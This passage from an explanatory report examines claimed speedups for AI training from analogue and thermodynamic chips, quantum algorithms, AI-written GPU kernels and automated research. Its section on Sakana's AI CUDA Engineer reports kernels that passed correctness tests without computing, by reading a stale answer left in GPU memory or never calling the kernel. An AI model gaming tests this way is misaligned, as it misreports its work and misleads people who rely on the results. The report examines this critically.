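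The paper's model counts the time for solving, multiplying and converting signals, but doesn't list the time to write the matrix into the cells. Writing it there is worthwhile only if the system solves many equations with the same matrix. In that case a digital computer also saves work, because it can factorise the matrix once and reuse the result. At size 128, the first equation takes about 1.4 million operations and each further one about 33,000. Much of the projected advantage would disappear if the baseline were a digital program that does this.

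### Why solving equations faster barely helps training

Ordinary training consists mostly of matrix multiplication and almost never requires inverting a matrix. By Amdahl's law, a device that speeds up only inversion would barely reduce training time.

Inversion would matter for second-order training methods, which Zuo's team lists among the possible applications. For a layer with 8,192 inputs, some of these methods invert an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix. By the paper's formulas, 32 × 32 arrays would need 6,561 rough inversions and about 183,000 precise multiplications for each cycle of refinement. Many of the multiplications could run in parallel, but this is still far more work than inverting a 16 × 16 matrix.

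Making the arrays larger is also hard. The feedback circuit has to activate all its rows and columns at once, which produces large currents, and it amplifies noise in the wires. The team expects arrays of 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 to be large enough for substantial gains, but even a 32 × 32 array would need a new chip design.

### How Extropic computes with noise

Extropic's chip makes use of random noise, which digital engineers normally try to keep from changing a 0 into a 1. Its basic circuit is the pbit (probabilistic bit), whose output voltage moves randomly between two levels that stand for 0 and 1. A control voltage sets the share of time the output spends at each level. The chip is called "thermodynamic" because the noise comes from the random motion of electrons in a warm circuit. According to Extropic's *TSU 101 An Entirely New Type of Computing Hardware* (2025), the complete device takes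 the parameters of a probability distribution as input and produces random samples from it.

Such samples are useful because generating an image can also be a matter of sampling. A generative model assigns a probability to every possible picture, with high values for pictures that resemble its training data, and then draws one at random. Extropic uses energy-based models, which define the probability through a quantity called energy. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, by Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), most of them at Extropic, uses the form

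**E(x) = −β × (Σ J_ij x_i x_j + Σ h_i x_i)**

**probability of x ∝ e^(−E(x))**

where each x_i is +1 or −1 and stands for one pbit. J_ij says how strongly pbits i and j tend to agree, h_i is the bias of pbit i towards +1, and β sets the overall strength of these effects. Low-energy patterns are the likely ones. Training adjusts the J and h values until pictures like those in the training data have low energy.

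Nobody can list the probability of every possible picture, so the chip uses Gibbs sampling. It updates each pbit at random, with a probability that depends only on its neighbours:

**probability that x_i = +1 is σ(2β × (Σ J_ij x_j + h_i))**

The response of Extropic's pbits to their control voltage nearly follows the S-shaped curve σ, so the only other circuit needed for an update is a simple one that adds up the neighbours' signals. The chip arranges the pbits in two groups, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, and connects each pbit only to pbits in the other group. It updates all the black ones together, then all the white ones. After enough rounds, the pattern of +1s and −1s is a random sample from the model.

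Gibbs sampling can need a very large number of steps. If a model has learned pictures of both dogs and aeroplanes, its energy landscape has two deep valleys with a high ridge between them, because almost no picture is half dog and half aeroplane. Gibbs sampling moves in small random steps, and the chance of a step uphill falls exponentially with the height of the climb, so the sampler can stay in one valley practically forever. This problem gets worse as the model fits the data better.

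Jelinčič's team avoids the problem by chaining several simple models. The first starts from random dots, and each removes a little noise. Each model only has to find likely pictures close to the one it received, so its landscape has fewer deep valleys. Diffusion models, the standard image generators, work on the same principle but use a neural network for each step.

### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

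Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) says that running these chains on its hardware "could be 10,000x more energy efficient" than modern algorithms on GPUs. The figure compares the energy needed to generate one image with a trained model. It doesn't measure speed or training, and the hardware existed only as a simulation on GPUs.

The test used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, reduced to pure black and white. Each model in the chain had 4,900 pbits and ran for 250 rounds. The energy per image is then roughly

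**number of models × rounds × pbits × energy per update**

The team had built and measured the pbit's core random-number circuit, which used about 0.35 femtojoules per bit (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). It added calculated values for the clock, the wires and the circuit that combines the neighbours' signals, and estimated that a complete update would use around 2 femtojoules. The detailed estimate comes to 1.6 nanojoules for each model, or about 13 nanojoules for a chain of eight.

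Jelinčič and colleagues compared the simulated device with an Nvidia A100 running several standard image generators. They scored image quality with FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better. The device scored about 28 in its typical set-up. A variational autoencoder, a network that turns random numbers into an image in one pass, scored 27.4. It used a measured 150 microjoules per image on the A100, or 40 microjoules when the team calculated the energy from the chip's specifications. Those figures are about 12,000 and 3,000 times the device's 13 nanojoules.

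The GPU baseline is fairly weak. The calculated figure assumes FP32 arithmetic at 19.5 trillion operations per second and 400 watts. An H100 working in 16 bits can do about 29 times as many operations per joule, and black-and-white pictures of clothes are unlikely to need 32-bit precision. If the network used the H100 perfectly, the ratio would fall from 3,000 to about 100. A network this small probably wouldn't, so the realistic ratio is somewhere between 100 and 3,000.

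The estimate for Extropic's device is also optimistic. Jelinčič's team says that its energy model "almost certainly underestimates" how much a complete device would consume, but that such models are usually accurate to within a factor of ten. The team argues that the energy it left out, such as that used to store the parameters and communicate with other chips, would be small. That holds only if the chip keeps the same parameters for many images, because writing new ones takes much more energy than keeping them.

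The paper also gives enough detail to estimate the device's speed. A pbit takes about 100 nanoseconds to produce a fresh random value, and one round needs two updates. Generating an image takes eight models with 250 rounds each, or 0.4 milliseconds. The paper estimates that a chip six millimetres wide could hold a million pbits, enough to generate roughly 500,000 images per second if all of them worked in parallel. An A100 that draws 400 watts and uses 150 microjoules per image generates about 2.7 million per second. Extropic's chip would be far smaller and use a tiny fraction of the power, but it would be about five times slower.

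Extropic paid an independent researcher to replicate the simulations and published the code. This supports the results on image quality but can't confirm the energy figure, which depends on hardware that didn't exist. Peer reviewers can likewise check the reasoning behind an energy estimate but can't measure the device.

### Colour images and the cost of the neural network

Fashion-MNIST is among the easiest image tests, so the team also tried CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Because black and white pixels can't represent these well, the team built a hybrid in which the chain of energy-based models generates patterns of bits and a neural network translates between those patterns and photographs.

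The hybrid scored about 60. An ordinary image generator needed about 500,000 parameters to match that score, while the hybrid's neural network needed only 65,000 to generate an image, although the simulated thermodynamic part had another 8 million. The paper estimates a total energy saving of roughly a factor of ten.

Amdahl's law explains why the gain fell from 10,000-fold to 10-fold. The neural network still runs on a conventional chip and uses most of the remaining energy. A score of 60 is also poor, since standard diffusion models had reached below 4 on this test by 2020. Jelinčič and colleagues call the hybrid a naive first attempt and note that they trained its two parts separately, so better versions seem likely. They also warn against expecting the thermodynamic part to handle complicated data alone, because a pattern of connections that is easy to wire may not suit the data.

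### Extropic's Z1 chip

In the summer of 2026, Extropic announced Z1, its first large chip. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) lists 269,568 pbits, each connected to 16 others, a sampling rate above 50 million per second and a power draw below one watt. At the time of the announcement, the company had finished the design and sent it for manufacture. It plans to give customers early access in 2027 and to build a cluster with a billion pbits. Its earlier chip, X0, has only a few pbits and is mainly for experiments.

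The announcement repeats the figure of 10,000, now as "up to 10,000x greater energy efficiency than GPUs" for "the right workloads". The company wrote in 2025 that its hardware "could" be that efficient, and in 2026 that it "can deliver" the gain. The announcement contains no measurement of Z1 that justifies the stronger wording.

According to the published specifications, the chip draws at most one watt and each pbit updates at least 50 million times a second. At those limits, each update takes about 74 femtojoules. That is 37 times the 2 femtojoules in the paper's estimate, and would reduce a 10,000-fold saving to about 270-fold. The true energy per update may be much lower, and tests of the finished chip should show the actual figure.

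Other groups are at a similar stage. The British research funder ARIA (2026) reports that Normal Computing's thermodynamic chip, CN101, works in silicon, but that it is unclear how far the approach can scale or whether it will work for other models. Kerem Çamsarı, who co-founded a company in the same field, leads a university group that built a probabilistic computer with a million p-bits. In UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, he says "the real question" is whether such hardware can beat conventional machines in cost and speed on the tasks it suits.

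### Larger models, optical chips and the cost of rewriting

Other analogue hardware has run larger models than Extropic's has. An optical processor multiplies by changing the brightness of a light beam and adds by collecting several beams on one detector. In April 2025 the company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that its optical processor ran versions of ResNet and the language model BERT with accuracy close to that of digital chips. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt, which is less efficient than an H100 GPU, which performs 1.4 trillion at its dense 16-bit peak.

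IBM researchers reported in 2025 adapting language models with roughly one to four billion parameters to tolerate the noise of analogue chips. In simulations, the adapted models did about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights. The team adapted the models on conventional hardware, so this result is also about running models rather than training them.

The large gains of single circuits shrink in complete systems partly because analogue results have to be converted to digital form before a computer can store them or send them to another chip. The multiplication itself takes an analogue array very little time or energy. In Zuo's system, the converters already take up most of the area. Larger arrays need fewer conversions per multiplication. A 256 × 256 array does 65,536 multiplications for 256 results, whereas an 8 × 8 array does only 64 for 8.

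Noise limits the precision of each operation. Slicing and repeating, as Zuo's team did, can recover precision, but every slice and repetition takes time and energy. Neural networks need less precision than wireless or scientific calculations, so they suit analogue multiplication well. Training needs more precision than running a finished model, because many of its updates are tiny and a cell with eight levels can't store a change smaller than one level.

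The largest obstacle to training on an analogue chip is rewriting its cells. A manufacturer can write a finished model's weights into the cells once, but training changes the weights at every step. Zuo's team writes a cell by applying a voltage pulse, measuring the conductance and correcting it until it is in the right range, which takes much longer than the 60 nanoseconds of a multiplication. With batches of 4 million tokens, the 23.8 trillion tokens of Beam's first training stage would take about 6 million steps. An analogue chip that kept all the weights up to date would have to adjust its cells at every step, and repeated writing gradually wears them out. Developers could keep the exact weights in digital memory and update the analogue copy less often, but much of the work would then go back to the digital chip.

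## Quantum computers and exponentially faster learning

The Peking University circuit solves the equation Ax = b with electric currents. A quantum algorithm from 2008 is meant to solve the same equation exponentially faster than a classical (ordinary) computer, and many proposals for exponentially faster machine learning build on that algorithm. An exponential speedup describes how running time grows with the size of the problem. Unlike a millionfold speedup, it implies no particular factor on a given problem.

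Suppose a classical computer needs N steps for a problem of size N, and a quantum computer needs (log₂ N)³. Doubling N doubles the classical steps but adds only 1 to log₂ N.

| Problem size N | Classical steps | Quantum steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 1,024 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 1 million | 8,000 | 131 |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 1.1 trillion | 64,000 | 17 million |
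| 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 125,000 | 9 billion |

If each quantum step takes ten billion times as long as a classical one, which is realistic, the quantum computer is slower in every row and becomes faster only just beyond the last one.

### Linear equations in logarithmic time

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1 in which each has a number called an amplitude. A set of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each pattern of 0s and 1s, so 30 qubits have about a billion. But measuring the qubits yields only one pattern, at random, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude.

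Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, store the N entries of b as the amplitudes of log₂ N qubits. Their algorithm, known as HHL, splits b into the directions that the matrix A merely stretches or shrinks, and divides each part by its stretch factor (the eigenvalue). The amplitudes of the result are the solution x. Leaving out constant factors, the running times are

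**quantum: log N × s² × κ² / ε**

**classical: N × s × √κ × log(1/ε)**

where s is the number of non-zero entries in each row of A, ε is the error, and κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. For a billion equations with ten entries per row and an error of 1%, HHL needs about 7,000 times fewer steps if κ is 10, but only seven times fewer if κ is 1,000.

Many older methods of machine learning come down to solving linear equations, so researchers soon proposed quantum versions of clustering, data fitting and support vector machines, which find a boundary between two classes. *Quantum machine learning*, a 2017 review in *Nature*, says that exponential speedups in linear algebra translate into speedups for a variety of learning algorithms. Ordinary neural-network training rarely requires solving such equations, so HHL, like the analogue solver, would do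 little to speed it up.

### Aaronson's fine print

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in 2015 why HHL's speedup is hard to use. Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, lists four conditions:

- The computer must load b quickly. If preparing the amplitudes takes a number of steps proportional to N, the exponential speedup is gone before the algorithm starts.
- It must also be able to apply A quickly, which usually means that A is mostly zeros and that the computer can look up the other entries in superposition.
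- The condition number must stay small as N grows.
- The user must need only a summary of x. A measurement can reveal, for instance, where x has very large entries, but reading out every entry takes at least N runs.

Even an application that meets all four conditions may have a fast classical method. Aaronson's example is a 2013 quantum algorithm that assigns an item to the nearer of two clusters in about log(mn)/ε steps, where m is the number of items in each cluster, n is the number of features and ε is the allowed error. The obvious way to load the data works only if no small group of entries is much larger than the rest. When that is true, a classical computer can sample entries at random and get the same answer in about log(mn)/ε² steps. With an allowed error of 1%, the quantum algorithm takes about 100 times fewer steps, however large the data set is.

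### The recommendation algorithm that lost its exponential advantage

Kerenidis and Prakash (2016) seemed to answer all of these objections in *Quantum Recommendation Systems*. A table of shoppers' preferences might have a row for each of 100 million users and a column for each of a million products, with each entry showing whether that user would like that product. A shop knows only some of the entries. If users fall into a small number k of types, a table with a simple structure (a matrix of rank k) approximates the full one, and the shop can use it to fill in the gaps.

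The known classical methods reconstructed the approximate table, which takes time polynomial in its dimensions. Kerenidis and Prakash noted that a shop needs only one good product at a time. Their quantum algorithm prepares a state whose amplitudes are the user's row of the approximate table, then measures it. Large entries are the most likely to come up, so the result is probably a good recommendation. The running time is polynomial in k and in the logarithm of the table's size. They also specified how to store the data so that it loads quickly.

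In *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018), the physicist John Preskill called this a significant speedup for a real-world application, but noted that nobody had a convincing argument that a classical computer couldn't match it. Ewin Tang set out to prove that no classical algorithm could, but in July 2018 Tang's *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* showed that one could.

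Tang's idea starts from the data structure that Kerenidis and Prakash use for loading, a binary tree. The bottom of the tree holds the squares of a row's entries, and each branching point above holds the sum of the two values below it. A classical program can start at the top and choose left or right at random, in proportion to the two values below. With a million products, it reaches an entry after about 20 choices, and the probability of reaching any particular entry is proportional to that entry's square. Measuring the quantum state gives the same probabilities.

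Such samples are enough for a lot of linear algebra. To estimate the inner product of two lists u and v (the sum of all the products uᵢvᵢ), the program draws a position i in this way from u and calculates

**(sum of all squares in u) × vᵢ / uᵢ**

For u = (3, 4) and v = (2, 1), each sample gives 16.67 with probability 9/25 and 6.25 with probability 16/25. The average is 10, the correct inner product. The number of samples needed depends on the required accuracy and the magnitudes of u and v, but not on how many entries they have.

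Tang's algorithm samples a limited number of rows and columns, finds the main patterns in that small table, and uses inner products to work out how strongly a user follows each pattern. It then combines the patterns and draws a product from the result. The running time again grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, so the quantum algorithm loses its exponential advantage. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) defines dequantisation as finding a classical algorithm that is inspired by a quantum one and at least as good. Tang's rule for fair comparisons is that the classical algorithm should get samples if the quantum one gets its data in a prepared state. The earlier comparison also had a weak baseline, because the classical methods did more work than the task required.

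Tang's algorithm is impractical as published because its running time includes the factors k¹² and 1/ε¹², which multiply to 10²⁴ for ten types of user and an error of 10%. Later work has reduced the exponents, and *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) concludes that a fourth-power gap remains and can't be closed. So quantum computers may still be much faster at this task, but not exponentially faster.

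Sampling works because a few patterns account for most of the table. It fails for the matrices HHL handles best, which have few entries per row but about as many important patterns as rows. Harrow and colleagues proved that such equations can encode any quantum computation, so a fast classical method for all of them would let classical computers simulate quantum ones quickly, which most experts consider impossible. Aaronson points out that the equations in this proof are extremely artificial. His more natural example is comparing one list with the Fourier transform of another. Every entry of the transform depends on the whole list, so a few samples reveal very little.

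### Ten billion times slower per operation

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, asked how large a quantum speedup must be to matter. They imagined a future machine with 10,000 logical qubits (qubits protected from errors) that takes 10 microseconds per step. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 200 steps, and the machine has room for 21 multipliers, so it can do 10,500 multiplications per second. By their figures, Nvidia's A100 GPU does 195 trillion operations per second, about 19 billion times as many.

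The data connection is also slow. The quantum machine reads at most one gigabit per second, compared with 10,000 for the A100. Loading a full table of 100 million users and a million products, at one bit per entry, would take 28 hours instead of ten seconds. Reading the 23.8 trillion tokens of Beam's first training stage once, at 17 bits per token, would take 4.7 days. So even if the machine calculated infinitely fast, it could speed up that 21.9-day stage by less than a factor of five.

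For problems with little data, the limit is the slow arithmetic. Many proposals for machine learning rely on a quadratic speedup like that of Grover's algorithm, which searches through candidates. If the quantum computer has to evaluate X candidates, the classical one has to evaluate about X². Let M be the number of 16-bit operations per evaluation, and let the classical chip be one designed for the task, with as many transistors as an A100 and a speed of 550 trillion operations per second. Then

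**classical time = X² × M / 550 trillion**

**quantum time = X × M / 10,500**

The two are equal when X is 550 trillion / 10,500, or about 52 billion. With one operation per evaluation, the quantum computer needs 52 billion / 10,500 = 5 million seconds, or 58 days, to break even. Against the A100 itself it would need about 20 days. With more useful evaluations, or with stronger speedups, the same formulas give:

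| Speedup | Break-even time at one operation per evaluation | At 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (X² to X) | 58 days | 158 years |
| Cubic (X³ to X) | 22 seconds | 6 hours |
| Quartic (X⁴ to X) | 0.4 seconds | 6 minutes |

Running the smallest GPT-2 on one token takes about 124 million operations, counting a multiplication and an addition together as one. With a quadratic speedup in searching for the model's best parameters, a quantum computer would catch up with a classical one after roughly 20 million years.

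Most of the assumptions favour the quantum computer, which doesn't exist yet and is compared with only one classical chip. But the assumption that the chip can run all the operations of an evaluation in parallel favours the classical side. Hoefler and colleagues calculate that in the extreme case where it can't, a quadratic speedup could give a practical advantage with up to several thousand operations per evaluation. They conclude that quantum computers suit problems with little data and a more than quadratic speedup, above all in chemistry and materials science. A quartic speedup for recommendations would be large enough by this calculation, but the shop would still have to load its data into the quantum computer.

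Current quantum computers are far less capable than the hypothetical one. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical advantage will require between a billion and a trillion quantum operations in one calculation. Recent demonstrations on artificial sampling problems used a few thousand.

### Quantum neural networks

Because HHL needs large, error-corrected machines, many researchers have turned to smaller circuits with adjustable settings, often called quantum neural networks. A classical computer tunes the settings to reduce a loss. No one has proved that these circuits give a speedup, so the case for them depends on experiments.

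*Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) found 55 papers on quantum machine learning that used the word "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three found that it didn't. It then tested 12 influential quantum models on 160 small data sets, using simulations of up to 18 qubits and tuning every model. Standard classical models did better overall. Removing entanglement, the link between qubits that makes a circuit hard to simulate, often did no harm or even helped. Bowles and Schuld work for Xanadu, a company that builds quantum computers, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

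They also show how honest researchers could produce such a one-sided literature. Suppose quantum models average 55% accuracy and classical ones 65%, and each of 100 researchers tries 20 quantum models but publishes only the best. With a realistic spread between models, the published quantum average is 74%. The study doesn't show how large circuits would perform, because nobody can simulate them.

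Larger circuits have a separate problem called the barren plateau. In many designs, nearly all settings give almost the same loss, and the differences shrink exponentially as qubits are added. A quantum computer estimates the loss by averaging many random measurements. If the variance of the loss halves with each qubit, detecting a typical difference in a 50-qubit circuit takes about 10¹⁵ repetitions, or more than 350 years at 10 microseconds each.

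Some designs provably avoid the plateau, but Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* that a design that does so usually loses its quantum advantage. The plateau arises because the loss measures the overlap of two objects in a space whose dimension grows exponentially with the number of qubits, and two typical objects barely overlap in a space that large. The designs that avoid it keep the calculation within a small part of the space, where a classical computer can usually do it too, sometimes after a quantum computer has supplied some initial measurements.

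Cerezo and colleagues found this pattern in the designs they examined, but it is not a theorem, and they constructed a contrived exception. A well-chosen starting point might also let a circuit train despite a plateau elsewhere. Even where a classical simulation takes polynomial time, it may be slow enough that a smaller quantum speedup is still possible.

### Learning from quantum data

The best evidence for an exponential advantage comes from data that are quantum to begin with, such as the state of a molecule or a material. The loading problem doesn't arise here, because the data never exist as a list of numbers.

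In a conventional experiment, a scientist measures each copy of an unknown quantum state separately and analyses the results on a classical computer. In *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2021), Huang, Broughton and colleagues transfer copies into a quantum memory and process them together. They prove that this requires exponentially fewer experiments for some tasks, and that processing two copies at a time is sometimes enough. They also demonstrate a substantial advantage on real hardware, using up to 40 qubits and 1,300 operations. *Foundations for learning from noisy quantum experiments* (2022) proves that an advantage can survive noise in the device. In this report's terms, the advantage is a gain in sample efficiency, and it applies to physics experiments rather than to text or photographs.

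### Exponentially less memory

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) does apply to ordinary data, but the exponential gain is in memory. The data stream through a small quantum computer without being stored. Suppose the algorithm must look up yes-or-no labels for N items in superposition. Each time a "yes" item arrives, the computer rotates that item's amplitude by a small angle and discards the sample. Over M samples, each item comes up about M/N times, so rotations of 180° × N/M add up to about a half turn, which marks the item. An algorithm with Q lookups needs a number of samples proportional to N × Q², so 100 lookups take 10,000 times as many samples as one.

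In simulations on film reviews and gene-activity data, the method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. The classical streaming methods needed about 10,000 times as many stored numbers for the same performance. Hoefler and colleagues assume roughly 1,900 physical qubits per logical qubit, and at that ratio 60 logical qubits would take about 115,000 physical ones.

Zhao and colleagues prove that classical machines with too little memory in general can't do these tasks, or need vastly more samples when the data keep changing. But the loading time still grows with N, and they acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice. Many problems need only a modest amount of memory, since a billion 32-bit numbers fit into four gigabytes.

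Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, tried to adapt the method to current quantum computers, with DNA sequence comparison as a test. The original version has to keep the quantum state intact while the entire data stream passes through. Markidis instead prepared the circuits in advance. This gives up the guaranteed memory advantage, and the circuits were still too long for today's devices.

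Other recent papers claim advantages on smaller machines, including *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (2026) and *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025). Past claims are a reason to wait for specialists in classical computing to respond. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025) describes a simulation of magnetism on a noisy quantum computer that beat brute-force classical methods. Other researchers then reproduced the results on classical computers by exploiting the structure of the problem.

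Quantum computers may be more useful for producing training data than for training. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that some quantum systems seem exponentially hard to simulate from scratch, yet simple classical models can predict their behavior after learning from examples. A quantum computer could generate those examples once, and ordinary chips would then train the models on them.

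## AI systems that speed up training code

Most training will run on GPUs for years, and language models can now rewrite some GPU programs to run faster. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes GPU programs called kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. Within days the company apologised because some of the kernels had passed its tests without doing the required computation.

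### Kernels that passed the test without doing the work

The system first uses a language model to translate an operation written in PyTorch into a CUDA kernel. A test program runs both versions on the same inputs and checks that the outputs match. Several language models then propose faster versions, four at a time, using up to five earlier kernels as examples. The test program times the proposals that give the right output, and the loop repeats.

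*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) used AI to speed up code for KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that range from single operations to whole networks. The typical speedup was far below 10-fold, even before any correction.

| Tasks | Median speedup over standard PyTorch | Median speedup over PyTorch's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.13× | 2.53× |
| Short sequences of operations | 1.54× | 1.45× |
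| Whole networks | 1.29× | 0.92× |
| All 250 | 1.34× | 1.49× |

On whole networks, the median kernel was slower than the code that PyTorch's compiler produces. The headline figure came from a few extreme cases. Multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, was one of the operations with a reported gain of at least 50-fold. This operation only rescales each row of the other matrix, so a baseline that treats the diagonal matrix as a full one does thousands of times more arithmetic than necessary.

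Other reported gains didn't exist. Users of X examined the published kernels and found that one showcase example was slower than the PyTorch code it was supposed to beat. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes this trick. The PyTorch version leaves its correct answer in the GPU's memory. If a kernel that does nothing is then given the same memory for its output, the test program reads the old answer and accepts it. The lab also found programs that contain a CUDA kernel but never call it, and programs that hand the job back to PyTorch. A search that keeps whichever program scores best will tend to find such flaws in the test if they exist.

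Sakana confirmed the memory flaw, said it had found others, and tightened its tests, according to a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the gain was closer to 10% to 100% (a 1.1- to 2-fold speedup) in preliminary results, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

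The company's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, supports the lower range. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised system with newer language models on 200 of the tasks. The average speedup was 3.13-fold across all 200, but only 1.49-fold after the team excluded tasks with loopholes. Some kernels that exploited loopholes had measured speedups of 50- to 120-fold.

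Later researchers have had to filter Sakana's original results before using them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana's on 59 tasks. For each task, it takes Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel, checks it for cheating, and moves on to the next fastest if the kernel fails the check. It doesn't rerun Sakana's kernels, so the comparison still relies on Sakana's timings.

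The original system couldn't have made training 100 times faster even if every kernel had been genuine, because it wrote kernels only for the forward pass, which calculates a network's output. Training also needs the backward pass, which takes about two thirds of the arithmetic. On the follow-up paper's stricter tests, the best forward kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch's, and the gains for backward kernels were smaller. If the entire forward pass became 2.5 times faster and the backward pass didn't change, training would be only about 1.25 times faster.

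### A 23% faster kernel and 1% less training time

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. One of its results was a matrix-multiplication kernel for Google's Gemini models that ran 23% faster than the version Google had been using, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites this gain as an example of AI improving AI.

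The two percentages show how much of the training time the kernel took up. If its share was p, then making it 1.23 times faster saved

**p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187 × p**

of the total. For this to equal 1%, p must have been about 5.3%. By Amdahl's law, a kernel 100 times faster, like those Sakana claimed, would have cut training time by only 5.3%, and an infinitely fast one by hardly any more.

The 1% is still valuable, because it would save about five hours, or 32,000 GPU-hours, on a run the size of Beam's first stage. It is also more impressive than a large speedup on neglected code, because Google's engineers already had good reason to tune this kernel.

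### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports a much larger gain on an entire training program. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The rewritten code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

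Anthropic warns that the 52-fold gain is not a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The training-time identity implies that, if the arithmetic and the number format were unchanged, the starting code used less than 2% of its hardware's peak speed. Otherwise, it must have done a lot of unnecessary arithmetic or used more precise numbers than it needed. A large run such as Beam's, at 21% utilisation, has much less room for improvement.

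The human comparison is also limited because four to eight hours is a short time for this kind of work. The first 15-fold gain in the NanoGPT speedrun took contestants eight months. Anthropic doesn't say in its post what a skilled human would achieve on its own task in a month.

The comparison between models is more informative because the task stayed the same. Speedups multiply, so they are easier to compare in doublings. Claude Opus 4 achieved about 1.6 doublings and Mythos Preview about 5.7, which is a large improvement in eleven months at a job that AI researchers do.

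Speeding up training code is only part of the job. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Code review has become a bottleneck, which the company describes as a case of Amdahl's law.

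### How automated research could speed itself up

A better kernel gives a one-time speedup, but many researchers expect a much larger effect if AI systems can do the whole job of an AI researcher. A company could then run many thousands of copies of its best system, and their discoveries would make the next generation of copies better or cheaper to run. Years of algorithmic progress might then happen in months, even with no new chips.

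Whitfill and Wu use a standard equation from the economics of innovation to work out when this would happen:

**dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ**

A is the quality of the algorithms and dA/dt is how fast it rises. F is research effort, which combines K, the computing power available for experiments, with L, the labour of human and AI researchers. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work when many researchers work in parallel. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later progress and is lower when good ideas get harder to find. θ is a constant.

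Suppose that AI systems can fully replace human researchers. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L grows in proportion to A. Suppose also, for now, that extra labour can make up for a lack of computing power. Research effort then grows with A as well, and the right-hand side grows as A to the power φ + λ. Growth speeds up by itself if

**φ + λ > 1**

and slows down if the sum is less than 1. As an illustration, take the well-known threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, at which the first doubling takes 7.6 months. Ten doublings make a gain of about a thousandfold.

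| φ + λ | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.7 years |
| 1 | 6.3 years |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years |
| 1.5 | 2.1 years |

A sudden increase in labour when automation arrives could turn years into months here, but the feedback alone doesn't. If research effort rises tenfold at the outset and λ is 1, every time in the table falls tenfold, and the 3.7 years become about four and a half months. If λ is 0.5, the tenfold effort speeds up progress only about 3.2 times, and the same gain takes 14 months.

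If the sum exceeds 1, the equation also predicts infinitely good algorithms within a finite time. In the third row, without the tenfold boost, that would take about five years. Since no algorithm can be infinitely good, the feedback must eventually weaken.

Nobody knows the sum for AI research. Whitfill and Wu report that earlier estimates for software allow for a sum above 1, but that the evidence is mixed and varies by field.

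### Experiments need computing power and time

The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and that the tests use computing power. A thousand times as many researchers with the same number of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. Whether this stops the feedback depends on how well labour can replace computing power in F. Whitfill and Wu use the form

**F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

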